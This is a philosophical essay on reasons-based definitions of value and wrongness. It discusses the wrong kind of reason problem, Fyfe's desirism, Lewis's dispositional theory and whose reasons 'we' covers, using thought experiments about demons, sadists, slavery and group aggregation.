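Even if things are good exactly when people have reason to favour them, it doesn't follow that being good consists in this. Buck-passers think it does, but some philosophers think they have the explanation backwards, and that we have reason to value friendship because it is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* sets out one argument for the buck-passers' view, which is that it is more economical. Someone who starts from value needs separate basic facts about what is admirable, lovable, shameful and so on, whereas someone who starts from reasons or fittingness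 can explain them all by a single relation between things and attitudes. Economy counts in favour of the buck-passing account but doesn't show that it is true, and the account also seems to give the wrong answer in some cases.

### The demon and the saucer of mud

In the standard counterexample, which Roger Crisp invented, a demon will punish you severely unless you desire a saucer of mud. You seem to have an excellent reason to desire the mud, but it is still worthless. The demon might instead demand that you admire the mud, or that you admire him. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem, and it can arise without a demon. Hedonists believe that only pleasure is good for its own sake, but they can also believe that people get more pleasure from life if they care about their friends for their own sake. They would then have reason to value friends in a way that, by their own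 theory, only pleasure deserves. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2006) point out in *Buck-Passing and the Right Kind of Reasons* that a definition of value shouldn't make hedonism incoherent, even if hedonism is false.

The natural solution is to count only reasons that come from the object. The mud's texture would then count, but the demon's threat would not, because it seems to be a fact about the advantages of desiring the mud. But we can restate a fact about the attitude as a fact about the object, since the mud has the property that desiring it will save you from punishment. Philip Stratton-Lake replied that this odd property adds no second reason. Lang (2008), in *The Right Kind of Solution to the Wrong Kind of Reason Problem*, agrees that there is only one reason, but answers that if we can describe it just as truly as a fact about the mud, the proposed rule doesn't exclude it. And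 when the demon demands admiration for himself, his determination to punish us is already an ordinary fact about the object.

Jonas Olson tried to repair the solution by excluding every reason that mentions the attitude in question. This excludes the demon's threat, which we can't state without mentioning desire or admiration, but it also excludes some good reasons. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that an admirable person may be more admirable for not caring whether anyone admires her.

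Another solution replaces reasons with fittingness. The threat may give you a reason to admire the mud, and may even mean that you ought to, but it does not make the mud worthy of admiration. Many philosophers share this judgement. Critics complain that they have no independent grasp of what "fitting" means, and some philosophers think that fittingness itself has to be explained by reasons of the right kind, which would bring back the original problem. If all else fails, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are prepared to define the right reasons as those that appeal to whatever makes the object valuable. This definition is circular, as they admit, so it would not help anyone find out whether the mud was valuable, but they think it could still show how value, reasons and attitudes are related.

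Scanlon thinks that in simple cases he can pick out the right reasons by asking what interests people have in things of that kind. If a demon threatens to torture anyone who doesn't buy his firm's hammers, they may be good hammers for appeasing the demon, but they are no better for driving nails. Scanlon is less sure where to draw the line when the question is what is good for a person. A man who believes that he ought to suffer for his sins seems, on his own view, to have a reason to want his life to go badly. Scanlon would say that this kind of reason couldn't make suffering good for the man. The line would presumably be even less clear with morality, where people disagree about what the relevant interests are.

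### Useful condemnation

Defining wrongness by reasons to condemn leads to the same problem in a more realistic form. Suppose money has disappeared from a village fund and the villagers are close to violence. Publicly condemning a clerk who only locked up the office would calm them. If an act is wrong whenever people have reason to condemn it, the clerk did wrong by locking the door.

Buck-passers sometimes say that the demon gives you no reason to admire the mud, only a reason to make yourself admire it if you can. That reply doesn't help much here, because people can't admire things at will but can condemn somebody in public to prevent a riot. It would be more promising to say that only an offender deserves condemnation, as Mill's version does when it ties wrongness to deserved punishment. But a definition of wrongness would then have to explain what makes someone deserve condemnation without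 relying on the fact that he did something wrong.

The problem is less serious for promotion than for inhibition. If a demon will destroy a town unless its people produce saucers of mud, we can say fairly naturally that producing the mud is good as a means of saving the town. It is harder to say that the clerk's behaviour was wrong as a means of preventing a riot.

Fyfe has an answer to the case of the clerk, because he defines a wrong act by what a person with good desires would do, not by whether people have reason to condemn it on a particular occasion. A person with good desires could have locked the door. Condemning the clerk would be useful, but his act gives no sign of a desire that people have reason to discourage.

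The difficulty returns when the threat concerns desires. Suppose a tyrant has a machine that detects a fondness for music, and he halves a town's food supply for as long as more than a few of its people have it. The townspeople then have many and strong reasons to promote an aversion to music. A person with the desires the townspeople have reason to promote would not play the violin, even alone in a cellar where nobody could hear, so playing it there is wrong by Fyfe's definition. He could accept this verdict, since he thinks that moral facts change with circumstances. He could also say that the town has even stronger reasons to promote a hatred of tyrants, but it would still have reasons to discourage music while the tyrant rules. Most people would probably say that the town had good reason to make music unpopular and that the violinist did nothing wrong.

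### The basketball objection

Horowitz thought Fyfe's reasons had no normative force, and he explained why with an example from basketball. A defender who wants to block a shot has a motivating reason to jump whenever his opponent pretends to shoot. But jumping before the opponent does is bad defence, however much the player wants to jump, because it tends to lose games. Horowitz concluded that facts about good and bad play don't depend on what anyone desires, and that moral facts don't either.

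Fyfe asked why it is bad for a basketball defender to jump early. He argued that explaining this eventually requires mentioning winning, and that somebody wants to win, whether it's the defender, the team's owners, the spectators or a sponsor. If nobody wanted anything from basketball, he reasoned, nobody would have a reason to play it. Horowitz replied that the definition of the game is enough to make sloppy defence bad, whether or not anybody wants to win.

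Horowitz then asked how Fyfe could tell a good carpenter from a bad one if all that matters is following desires. Fyfe answered that people hire carpenters because they want things like stable furniture, and that a good carpenter satisfies those desires. For basketball, he first said that the better player is the one who better fulfils the desires that players tend to satisfy. Horowitz pointed out that this would favour a hugely popular player who never won. Fyfe revised his answer, saying that words like "knife" and "carpenter" already include a reference to particular desires, so the popular loser is a good entertainer but a poor basketball player.

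Scanlon's treatment of hammers suggests that each of them was partly right. In his view, when we call a thing good of its kind, we measure it against certain possible reasons without claiming that anyone has them, which is why we can call a man a good assassin without approving of him. Jumping early can therefore be bad defence even if everyone in the arena wants the defender's team to lose. But this gives nobody a reason to stay on the ground unless they have some reason to care about the game, so basketball is a poor model for a morality that binds everyone. Horowitz himself defined a normative reason as something that would move anyone who knew enough about morality and wanted to be moral, which leaves out people who don't want to be.

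Fyfe replied that normative reasons in this sense are as fictional as ghosts, because an "ought" that never changes the course of a particle has no relevance to the real world. This test is too strict as it stands, because numbers don't change the course of particles either. Moore compared goodness to numbers, which he said have being but do not exist. His comparison may not explain much, but it means Fyfe needs an argument for treating normative reasons like ghosts rather than like numbers.

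Horowitz made a stronger point about the word "good" in "good reasons". For Fyfe, a good reason is a desire that people have reason to promote because it fulfils other desires. He denies that this is circular and calls it a feedback loop. On the planet in his model, once Alph has given Betty the desire to scatter stones, each one's desire is good because it serves the other's. Someone might still ask whether moving stones back and forth is worth doing. Fyfe can answer that Alph and Betty want to do it and that nothing else could make it worthwhile. He may be right, but people who disagree understand the word "worthwhile" as well as he does. A definition by motivating reasons therefore works only as a claim about what makes things good, and that claim requires desires to be the only reasons. A definition by normative reasons is closer to what people mean, but there is no generally accepted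 way to exclude the demon's reasons without relying on some notion of merit or value.

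## Which people could "we" refer to?

Even if philosophers agreed on which reasons count, they would still have to agree on whose reasons count. In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999, first published 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He lists "Who are 'we'?" as the fourth of five questions that this definition raises.

Lewis's definition refers to what we are disposed to value and the general definition to what we have reason to promote, but "we" plays the same part in both. By valuing a thing, Lewis means desiring to desire it. A man who is bored by opera but wishes he wanted to hear it values opera in this sense, while a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes does not value them. The ideal conditions are full imaginative acquaintance, in which a person imagines as fully as possible what the thing would be like.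 People can therefore be wrong about what is valuable. For example, a clerk may want to desire a hermit's life only because he hasn't fully imagined what its winters would be like.

Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denies that our beliefs about value are automatically true. How subjective the theory is in practice depends largely on who "we" are.

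### Lewis's answer

Lewis leaves open which group "we" refers to. In a passage quoted by Marques (2019) in *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law*, he describes a speaker who calls something a value and means that all mankind are disposed to value it. If that is too much to claim, the speaker falls back on everyone nowadays, then on everyone except perhaps "some peculiar people on distant islands", then on himself and the person he is talking to, and finally on himself alone. Lewis describes the commitment as "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise".

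A claim about value is a claim about everyone if everyone's dispositions agree under ideal conditions, and about fewer people if their dispositions differ. Nolan (2021) writes in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, in the limiting case, someone talking of what is valuable may be speaking only for himself.

If "we" refers only to the speaker, claims about value are hard for other people to refute. Suppose a man says that solitude is a value, and it turns out that nearly everybody who fully imagined years without company would want to be rid of any taste for it. He has to give up the claims about wider groups, but he can still stand by the claim about himself. That claim would be false only if he would not want to want those years after fully imagining them. He could easily be mistaken about himself in this way.

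In *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, López de Sa (2008) takes "we" to mean the speaker and those relevantly like him, who are the people with exactly his disposition towards the thing in question. This meaning lets the group change from topic to topic, since people who share his disposition towards solitude may not share his disposition towards opera. But it also excludes anyone who would disagree with him, so his own disposition settles every question, even though a claim about "us" sounds like a claim about many people.

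Who López de Sa's "we" refers to also depends on the speaker's dispositions. If a different upbringing had left the speaker disposed to value cruelty, even under ideal conditions, "we" would have referred to the people who shared that disposition, and cruelty would have been good. One way to avoid this result is to let "we" mean people with the dispositions they actually have. The speaker can then say that cruelty would still have been bad in a world whose inhabitants valued it. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things values, but he admits that it "comes too close for comfort". Anyone who uses the general definition faces the same choice. If we say that cruelty would be bad even among people who had reason to promote it, we are relying on our own reasons, not theirs.

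Marques reports the philosopher Andy Egan's objection to both ends of Lewis's list. If "we" means absolutely everybody, there may be no values, because there may be nothing that everybody would value under the right conditions. If it means a smaller group, humans and Martians each have their own values, and a human who calls something a value no longer seems to contradict a Martian who denies it. This second problem is a standard one for relativism.

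The first difficulty arises only if every member of the group must have the disposition. Lewis relaxes this requirement when he allows for the people on distant islands. When he moves from mankind to two people talking, he instead makes the group smaller. A definition has to specify both which group counts and how much of it must have the reason.

### From one speaker to every rational agent

Suppose the owner of a dye works tells her investors, "We have reason to keep emptying the vats into the river."

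If "we" just means "I", she is right, because dumping saves her money. This reading makes "good" sound like "good for me", but even value for one person need not depend on that person's reasons alone. In *Buck-Passing Personal Values*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2008) argues that philosophers can analyse what is valuable for somebody in terms of reasons to hold certain attitudes for that person's sake. Other people can hold such attitudes. For example, a vaccination is good for a baby who doesn't know what it is, and her parents have reason to want it for her sake.

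Scanlon's view also counts against the one-person reading. Fjellstrom (2007), in *Signal, Definition, Function, Constitution or What?*, reports Scanlon's remark that anyone who calls a thing valuable is claiming that other people have reason to value it too. A woman may treasure a cracked cup because her grandmother drank from it every morning, without expecting a stranger to have reason to value it as she does. If she calls the cup valuable, in Scanlon's sense, she is claiming that the stranger has reason to value it too. On this view, a speaker who moves to the end of Lewis's list, where only his own dispositions matter, is no longer claiming that the thing is valuable, only that he would value it.

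Scanlon's remark doesn't settle which others have reason to value the thing. Fjellstrom raises the further question of which speakers the buck-passing account is about. We would need to know this to test whether the account correctly reports what "valuable" means, and he complains that its defenders don't indicate it. As with Mill's readers, these speakers need not be the people whose reasons count.

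The investors are the next candidates. They share the owner's profits, so her claim is also true of speaker and hearers together, as it is when Finlay's rugby captain addresses his team. But a speaker can say "we" without assuming that her hearers already agree. Queloz and Krishnan, in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, quote Bernard Williams's explanation that his own "we" works "through invitation". He was asking readers to consider how far they and he thought the same things. If the owner uses "we" this way, an investor with grandchildren downstream can decline the invitation without showing that the owner has said anything false. People often talk this way, and it helps them find out what they have in common, but it is less useful in a definition. A definition needs a group whose reasons make the claim true or false, and nobody knows who belongs to this group until the hearers have replied.

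"We" could refer to a society, which is a larger group, but the owner belongs to more than one. The people of her town live upstream of the damage and depend on the factory's wages, so they may well have reason to keep the dumping going. Her country also includes the fishing villages at the river's mouth, and its people may have more reason to stop the dumping.

Most people now alive have never heard of the river. Unless they care about rivers in general, they have no reason to promote or inhibit the dumping, so it is false both that most people have reason to promote it and that most have reason to inhibit it. A definition with this reference group would therefore fail to classify many local wrongs. It could avoid this problem if it were applied to dumping in general, since nearly everyone lives downstream of somebody, or if it counted only the people with a reason one way or the other.

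Lewis lists "all humans" separately from "all humans now alive". The first group is larger and includes people who will be born after the factory has closed and will live with the poison in the riverbed. They cannot praise or condemn anyone today, so a definition that counts their reasons has to count reasons that nobody can yet act on.

The widest group "we" could refer to is all rational agents, meaning any beings, human or not, that can act for reasons. If reasons depend on desires, a Martian who wants nothing from the Earth has no reason to care about the river. This reading is therefore most useful to philosophers who think some reasons apply to every agent regardless of what she wants, or that all rational agents would want the same basic things if they thought clearly enough.

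Even the widest of these groups leaves out the fish, and probably the newborn babies in the fishing villages. Their suffering can still matter, because the choice of a reference group determines whose reasons count, and those reasons can concern anyone. Even if a definition counts only the reasons of agents who can respond to things, those agents have very strong reasons to protect creatures who can't.

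### Each, most and together

A claim that "we have reason" to do something can be true of a group in at least three ways: each of us has reason to do it, most of us do, or our combined reasons for doing it outweigh our combined reasons against. Fyfe's phrase "many and strong" draws on the second and third without specifying which is meant.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. An estate has 90 masters and 10 servants. The servants bow, stand aside on the stairs and never contradict anyone. Each master gains 2 from this deference, and each servant loses 20. Suppose these numbers also measure the strength of each master's reason to promote deference and each servant's reason to inhibit it.

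The masters have reason to promote deference, for instance by praising a servant who knows his place. The servants have reason to inhibit it, though doing so may be risky. Deference is therefore good on all three readings if "we" are the masters and bad on all three if "we" are the servants, since everyone within each group has the same reason. The readings give different results only when "we" means everyone on the estate.

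A headcount then favours deference by 90 to 10, but summed strength goes against it, because the masters' reasons add up to 180 and the servants' to 200. "Each of us has reason" gives no verdict, since not everyone has reason to promote deference or to inhibit it. By the general definition, deference is then neither good nor bad, which is an odd result for a practice that matters so much to the people on the stairs.

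The headcount would be the same if each servant lost 2,000. Lewis's exception for a few people on distant islands carries some of the same risk. The exception seems harmless if those people are eccentrics with no stake in the matter, but here they are the people who bow.

Adding up strengths takes account of how much the servants lose, but it does not reliably protect them. If each lost 17 instead of 20, their total would fall to 170 and the sum would favour deference. It would also favour deference if 11 more masters moved in, since 101 masters would gain 202 against the servants' 200. Widening the reference group could have the same effect. Suppose 50 people in the next village like the look of an orderly estate and gain 0.5 each from the servants' manners. Counting them adds 25 to the masters' 180, which makes 205 against 200. Whether a wider "we" is kinder to those at the bottom therefore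 depends on what the newcomers have reason to want.

Summing also assumes that we can compare the strength of different people's reasons. Suppose we work out a servant's numbers from what she chooses and which risks she takes. Her choices can show that avoiding a day of bowing matters to her twice as much as a good dinner, but not whether either matters more to her than wine matters to her master. If we halved all her numbers, they would fit her choices, including the gambles she accepts, just as well. But if we did this for all 10 servants, their total loss would fall to 100, and deference would come out ahead by 180 to 100.

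Money is an unreliable unit for these comparisons, because a servant who would give a month's wages to stop bowing may still be offering less than her master spends on wine. Most people are still confident that some comparisons between people make sense. They would say that a broken leg is worse for one person than a missed train is for another, and they might judge the servants' humiliation in the same way. Such judgements are good enough for lopsided cases, but not for one as close as 180 against 200. The main advantage of headcounts and "each of us" over summing is that they don't require comparisons between people.

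Another peculiarity of the sum is that its balance, 20 against deference, is not itself anybody's reason. Each servant's reason is her own loss, which also happens to be 20. A master can accept the arithmetic and still have only his own reason of 2 to keep the servants bowing. If reasons depend on desires, the total gives him a reason to stop only if he cares about the servants or wants to act on what the whole estate has reason to do. "Each of us has reason" at least applies to every member separately, whereas "our reasons taken together" seems to require somebody who acts for the group, such as a council, or who is willing to judge without taking any particular member's position.

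Lewis would ask what the masters would want to want after fully imagining deference, rather than treat their present tastes as final. Fully imagining deference presumably includes imagining what it is like to defer. Some masters might then be ashamed of enjoying their servants' deference, but others might imagine the servants' lives very vividly and enjoy their own lives even more.

### Williams on two uses of "we"

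In "Wittgenstein and Idealism", a lecture from the early 1970s, Williams distinguished two uses of "we". The first contrasts one group with other people or beings, while the second does not pick out one group among several, so there is no "they".

In a later lecture, *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (Williams, 2000), Williams drew a closely related distinction between an inclusive and a contrastive "we". The inclusive "we" covers any beings with whom humans might conceivably communicate about the nature of the world. The contrastive "we" means humans as opposed to other possible beings or, for many human practices, some smaller group. He thought science might aim at a description of the world that any competent investigators could reach, even if their senses and culture were nothing like ours. But he thought we need concepts rooted in our own practices and history to make sense of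 our activities. He believed these concepts are no worse for being local, and that it is a mistake to assume a view from no particular perspective would be better for every purpose.

Nearly all the candidates for the reference group are contrastive. The owner's investors don't include the fishermen, people now alive don't include their descendants, and humanity doesn't include the Martians. Only "all rational agents" comes close to the inclusive use. Nobody can count every being with whom humans might conceivably communicate, or add up the strengths of their reasons, so of the three readings, only "each of us has reason" still makes sense. On that reading, "we have reason to discourage cruelty" means that every such being has that reason, including those whom cruelty could never affect. It is much easier to show that a contrastive "we" has reason to discourage something, but then the people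 outside the group can ask why their reasons didn't count.

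## Does "we" bring in one society's values?

People outside a contrastive "we" can also suspect that the insiders are passing off their own customs as morality. Montaigne mocked this habit in the sixteenth century. He wrote in "Of Cannibals" that "each man calls barbarism whatever is not his own practice", and added that people always find the perfect religion and the perfect political system in the country where they live. Miranda Fricker, in *Styles of Moral Relativism*, points out that philosophers often quote the first remark to show that Montaigne was a relativist, and overlook the mockery in the second. She thinks his target was France, then in a religious civil war. He agreed that cannibalism was horrible, but thought it more barbarous to torture a living man than to roast and eat a dead one.

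The complaint that "we" brings in one society's values could mean three things when made against the general definition, and each needs a separate answer. A theorist may assume that everybody has the reasons his own neighbours have. The desires that supply the reasons may be products of the society he is judging. Or one group within the "we" may be so large, or want things so strongly, that its reasons always outweigh everyone else's.

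### Generalising from familiar people

Fyfe's list of the aversions that "virtually everybody" has reason to promote includes aversions to lying, killing and acting in ways that intimately affect people without their consent. In the comments on *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts*, Matthew Fuller asked him for social science data instead of philosophy. Fuller compared him to believers in Intelligent Design who see no need to check whether their theory is useful, and suggested that he test his own on issues where people disagree, such as abortion, the death penalty or the tax code. Fyfe first referred him to essays already on the blog. He later conceded that the project would need to connect to research in neuroscience, evolutionary theory and other fields, but added that working out which forms of argument are valid was also useful.

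A participant in *While we're on the subject of metaethics*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had a similar complaint about a short e-book that one of Fyfe's readers wrote to explain the theory. Rape and child abuse are easy examples because everyone already knows which conclusion to defend, so a bad method will reach it as easily as a good one. The e-book then suggests that people who want a stable economy may thwart millions of desires if they wrongly believe that libertarian policies will produce one. The participant thought the e-book's author was smuggling in a contentious claim, and that words like "if" and "may" didn't excuse it.

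Some items on Fyfe's own list are also more doubtful than others. Almost anyone has reason to discourage killing, whatever else she wants, because people can't fulfill their desires once they are dead. The item about consent is more doubtful. Where parents choose their children's spouses, many people would deny that they have any reason to discourage the practice. They could be wrong, but to show that, Fyfe would have to find out how arranged marriages affect the desires of everyone involved. Surveys of what different societies value would help only a little, because people can value a practice that they have reason to discourage.

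This charge applies to Fyfe's evidence but not to his definition, since he accepts that his generalisation could turn out to be false. When Fuller asked whether ignorant people could be left out of the calculation, Fyfe answered that people who feel sure of the right answer are sometimes the ignorant ones. He thought it better to include virtually everybody and rely on free debate to change minds. This sensible rule doesn't supply the missing data, but it does rule out ignoring unfamiliar people on the grounds that they are ignorant.

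### Desires that upbringing instilled

Even with perfect data, we would only know what people want and what would fulfil their desires. People get many of their desires from the society they grew up in, so whatever their upbringing produced seems likely to count as good under a definition based on those desires.

Fyfe can give the answer he gave Horowitz, that we evaluate desires by other desires in a feedback loop, not a circle. Parents' desires lead them to praise certain desires in their children, who grow up and praise or condemn desires in turn. Each stage causes the next, and nobody has to assume that the desires at any stage are good. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity.

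It doesn't show that the loop would end up in the same place wherever it started. Suppose people in one valley learned as children to love silence, and people in another learned to love singing. Singing would disturb nearly everyone in the first valley, so people there have reason to discourage it. People in the second valley find silent evenings dismal, so they have reason to teach their children songs. In each valley, people's desires give them reason to repeat the upbringing that produced those desires. This seems harmless with singing, but suppose people in a third valley raise girls to want only to please their husbands. The grown women then have reason to raise their daughters the same way, and their husbands have reason to help.

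However, upbringing can't make people want just anything, and Fyfe claims only that some desires are malleable. Most people hate pain and hunger however their parents raised them, and these aversions give them reasons that no society has to instil. A girl whose family binds her feet has a reason against the practice because it hurts, even if she and everyone she knows admire small feet. Because of such desires, the loop can't justify just any practice. They probably help much more in judging torture than in judging questions of privacy or marriage.

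Fyfe himself relies on upbringing to explain away awkward intuitions. In *Kmeson's 2nd question exotic choices* (2008), he answered a reader, Kmeson, who imagined that he couldn't change anybody's desires but could turn a knob to greatly satisfy one agent at the expense of another agent's weaker desires. Fyfe advised turning the knob to a position that gave the two some equality, even if this satisfied less desire overall. He argued that in real life a person's tenth $100 is usually worth less to him than his first, so people have reason to make one another uncomfortable with one person getting everything. Kmeson would bring this discomfort to the imaginary case, where it might serve no purpose. Fyfe said the same about a doctor who could kill one healthy patient to save five sick ones. People want their neighbours to be averse to such killings, because killers often wrongly convince themselves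 that they are doing more good than harm.

This plausibly explains why a useful aversion still feels right in a case where it isn't useful. But Fyfe assumes that our emotions are the ones people generally have reason to want us to have, when they may only be the ones that parents, priests or employers had reason to want. A planter's son in 1850 may have felt disgust at a runaway slave because the people who raised him had reason to want him to feel it. If Fyfe sets aside trained reactions when they count against his theory, he can't appeal to them when they support it, for instance when readers share his view of slavery.

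Later generations may find our own reactions just as strange. An essay in The Philosopher predicts that future members of "our" group will be appalled by our prisons, call centres, arms trade and atomic weapons, and will wonder how we tolerated them for so long. If they are appalled because we overlooked reasons we already had, Fyfe can agree that we were wrong. But if they are appalled only because their upbringing gave them different desires, his theory implies that each group is right about its own time.

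### A thousand sadists

The objection that the stronger side's reasons always win is harder to answer. Critics often illustrate it with a thousand sadists who all want to torture one child. They ask why people who evaluate desires by their effects on other desires should weaken the sadists' desire to torture rather than the child's aversion to being tortured.

Martin Freedman, who defends desirism, suggested some answers under the name faithlessgod (2008) in a forum discussion, *Preference Satisfaction versus Desire Fulfilment*. He pointed out that praise and condemnation usually can't change an aversion to torture. If the sadists lost their desire, nobody's desires would be thwarted. Removing the child's aversion wouldn't help the sadists, because they want to cause pain and the child would no longer feel any.

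Another participant, DanielLC, suspected that people adjust arguments like these until they get the intuitive answer. He suggested replacing the child with a rich man, the torture with taxes that cost him more than he got back, and the sadists' pleasure with other people's government benefits. In this case, Freedman's test seems to count against the people who want the benefits, since nobody would tax the rich man if no one wanted them. But Fyfe accepts taxation. He could say that the benefits serve desires that praise and blame can't remove, such as a sick person's desire for medicine. That would explain why taxes differ from torture, but it would make the answer depend on which desires happen to be malleable.

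A third participant, PhilosopherKing, thought the sadists would condemn torture, since none of them would want to be in the child's place. Freedman replied that social groups often have double standards, so the sadists might expect protection from torture and still have no qualms about torturing socially acceptable victims. He considered this rationally unjustifiable, but it is a problem for any argument that relies on people's fear of suffering the same treatment.

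Fyfe comes closest to discussing the sadists in his reply to Kmeson. He wrote that if one of the agents turned out to want to inflict pain, Kmeson should react by thinking, "That desire does not count." Other people have reason to encourage this reaction because someone who reacts this way is a safer neighbour. Fyfe admits that the desire to inflict pain might do very little harm within the imaginary case. He has explained how real people should feel about the sadists, but he hasn't shown that the people in a world of sadists would have reason to discourage sadism.

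### A majority that wants to thwart a minority

The same gap appears in Fyfe's answer to a reader called Shaun, in *A Desire to Thwart the Desires of a Minority* (2016). Shaun asked him to suppose that most people want a certain minority's desires to be thwarted. This desire seems to fulfil more desires than it thwarts, so it is good by Fyfe's definition. A person with good desires would act on it, so the right act is to thwart the minority's desires.

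Fyfe replied that even if most people have such a desire, we can still ask what reasons anyone has to preserve it. Members of the minority have reason to condemn it, and so does anyone who befriends them. More importantly, everybody is in some danger from violence, theft and fraud, so people generally have strong reasons to promote a broad aversion to thwarting others, which would protect the minority too. Fyfe thought nobody had offered an opposing reason. He said that if Shaun meant the majority's desire was beyond criticism, Shaun was assuming that desirism was false.

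Shaun's argument doesn't need that assumption, only the claim that the majority's reasons outweigh the minority's. The majority does have reasons, since anyone who wants to see the minority fail has a reason to want other people to help bring that about. Fyfe may be right that the reasons on the other side are stronger, but this is a factual claim that could be true of one society and false of another.

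A different point satisfied Shaun. He decided that when Fyfe says a desire "tends to fulfil" other desires, Fyfe must mean that more of those other desires would be fulfilled if everybody had the desire than if nobody did. This reading deals well with pure spite, because if nobody wanted the minority thwarted, nobody would be disappointed when it prospered, and its members would be better off. The reading is less helpful when the majority gets something else out of its hostility, such as the minority's farmland, because the hostility then serves other desires too.

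Fyfe also considered a majority whose members are cruel to the minority but always kind to one another, so they don't need a general aversion to cruelty for their own protection. He said such people would not be human, and that a science fiction author would have to fill in the details before anyone could work out what they ought to do. Humans would still have their own reasons to condemn the cruelty and side with the victims.

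This is a weak answer. Perfect kindness within the group may be alien, but the double standards Freedman describes are common enough among humans. And when Fyfe judges the planet by human reasons, he makes us the reference group instead of its inhabitants. The majority there could judge human kindness by its own reasons in the same way. So "we" does bring in one group's values here, even though that group is all of humanity.

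### Slavery and the accident of birth

Slaveholders want their cotton picked and, unlike sadists, don't need anyone to suffer. In *Morally Permissible Slavery*, a guest post for the blog Common Sense Atheism, Fyfe considers a society in which masters gain more from slavery than slaves lose. He begins by defending act utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most good, although he rejects it. He says it would justify forced labour mainly in cases where most of us already approve of it. For example, a country that conscripts soldiers forces its fittest people to work for everyone else's benefit, and many of them die. He thinks nineteenth-century slavery was different because the owners denied slaves even large benefits that would have required very little sacrifice from the owners.

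In desirism, the question is whether people generally have reason to promote a love of liberty, and Fyfe argues that they do. Neighbours who love liberty will mostly leave you to pursue your own ends, while those who don't will feel free to make you serve theirs. Your neighbours outnumber you, so one of them is much more likely to compel you than you are to compel them. A would-be master would also need assistants with no love of liberty, and such people are unreliable friends. Fyfe allows that other concerns can override the love of liberty, as they do in criminal law, taxation and perhaps conscription.

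The argument relies on each person's risk of ending up on the weaker side. Take the estate on which 90 masters each gained 2 from the deference of 10 servants, who each lost 20. Suppose all 100 people drew lots every year for the servants' places. Each would then have a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 2 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, an average loss of 0.2 a year. Everyone, including this year's masters, would have some reason to end the arrangement.

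If birth decides who serves, a master gains 2. If he has a chance *p* of becoming a servant, he can expect 2(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 2 − 22*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is less than 1 in 11. Below that risk, he has no self-interested reason to oppose the arrangement. Slavery is far worse than having to bow on the stairs, and if a slave lost 2,000 instead of 20, a risk of about 1 in 1,000 would be enough to turn a self-interested master against it. Fyfe's argument is quite strong for societies like those of the ancient Mediterranean, where pirates or a lost war could make a free person a slave, but weak for the American South, where the law made slavery hereditary through the mother and a white planter ran practically no risk.

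The planter also had reason to promote a love of liberty for white people only, which would protect him from his neighbours and let him keep his slaves. An overseer could share this restricted love of liberty and be a reliable friend to him. Fyfe would have to show that people have more reason to promote a love of liberty for everyone. He might say that men who grow up giving orders to slaves treat everyone else badly too. This is plausible, but it is another factual claim that could be true of some slave societies and false of others.

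Freedman faced this problem in *Why consider others when you don't need to?* (2010), where a reader called Kip imagined a Group B that could not influence the desires of a Group A by force, praise or blame. Kip asked why Group A should consider Group B's desires if it does better by ignoring Group B. Freedman first answered that the rest of the world could condemn Group A and refuse to trade with it. Kip then stipulated that there was no rest of the world. Freedman replied that Group B's desires would still be reasons that exist, so Group A could not truthfully claim to have considered every reason. Kip thought this missed the point, because Group A might define its moral words by its own members' desires, and nothing in the universe requires it to use Freedman's definition.

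Freedman also used a version of Fyfe's argument from risk. Age or illness can leave anyone unable to influence others, so people have a general interest in encouraging concern for the powerless. Kip agreed that this was a very good reason. But Freedman admitted that Group A might extend this concern only to its own sick and old, which would leave Group B "doomed to suffer forever".

Fyfe can still call Group A's conduct wrong, because his reference group is people generally, which includes Group B. Whether he should depends on how many members Group B has and how strong their reasons are. A further problem is that Group A might be able to change those reasons. The planter would like his slaves to enjoy serving him. If praise could teach them to enjoy it from childhood, their desires would no longer conflict with his, and desirism would give much less reason to object. Many people would say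 that this kind of slavery was worse, because the masters had taken away even the slaves' wish for freedom.

### Widening the circle

Richard Rorty, an American philosopher, largely accepted that "we" brings in one society's values. He thought that moral argument has to start from what people like us believe, and that our central beliefs are products of time and chance. He described himself as deliberately ethnocentric. According to Fricker, he wanted to replace the search for moral truth with a "conversation" aimed at solidarity, in which people keep expanding the group they call "us". On this view, a planter would become less cruel when he came to see his slaves as people like himself.

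Fricker objects that people who expand the circle of "we" do so for reasons such as justice or equality, and argue for these ideals as if others could be mistaken about them. She adds that powerless people often had nothing but these ideals to appeal to. She quotes the feminist philosopher Sabina Lovibond, who asked how anyone could expect her to give up grand stories of liberation when "my own emancipation is still such a patchy, hit-or-miss affair".

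On Rorty's account, the people who already count as "we" decide whom else to include. A slave can describe his suffering to them, and if they hate cruelty, as Rorty's liberals do, they have reason to listen. If they don't hate cruelty, he can try to change how they feel, but he can't appeal to any standard that binds both him and them.

Rorty borrowed the idea of a "we-intention" from an earlier American philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars. It is an intention someone has as a member of a group, expressed as "we shall" rather than "I shall". For Sellars, the group that mattered to morality was the community of rational beings. The slave belongs to this community whether or not the planter accepts him. But anyone who uses "we" in this way has to explain what rational beings would intend simply because they are rational, and Rorty, who hoped that conversation could replace reason, did not want to try.

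### Whose values are a society's values?

People who complain about "one society's values" tend to assume that each society has a single set of them. Medieval samurai are said to have had a custom called *tsujigiri*, in which a warrior tested his sword by trying to cut through a random passer-by with one blow. The philosopher Mary Midgley questioned whether medieval Japan really approved of the custom. Michele Moody-Adams developed her point, arguing that to claim the whole culture approved, one has to suppose that the passers-by would generally have consented to die. Neil Levy said that calling the custom permissible in medieval Japan lets "the rapacious Samurai" decide what counts as morality for everyone.

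Fricker, who reports this discussion, doubts that consent is quite the right test, since people may refuse to consent to something they would endorse on reflection. But she agrees with the conclusion, because the victim would have objected, and so would anyone who loved him or noticed that they could be next. She thinks philosophers make this mistake more easily about exotic places. Nobody is tempted to say the Sicilian mafia and the shopkeepers it threatens share a "mafia moral culture". Similarly, the essay in The Philosopher mentions that slavery had opponents in the ancient world, so saying that the ancients approved of it would be misleading.

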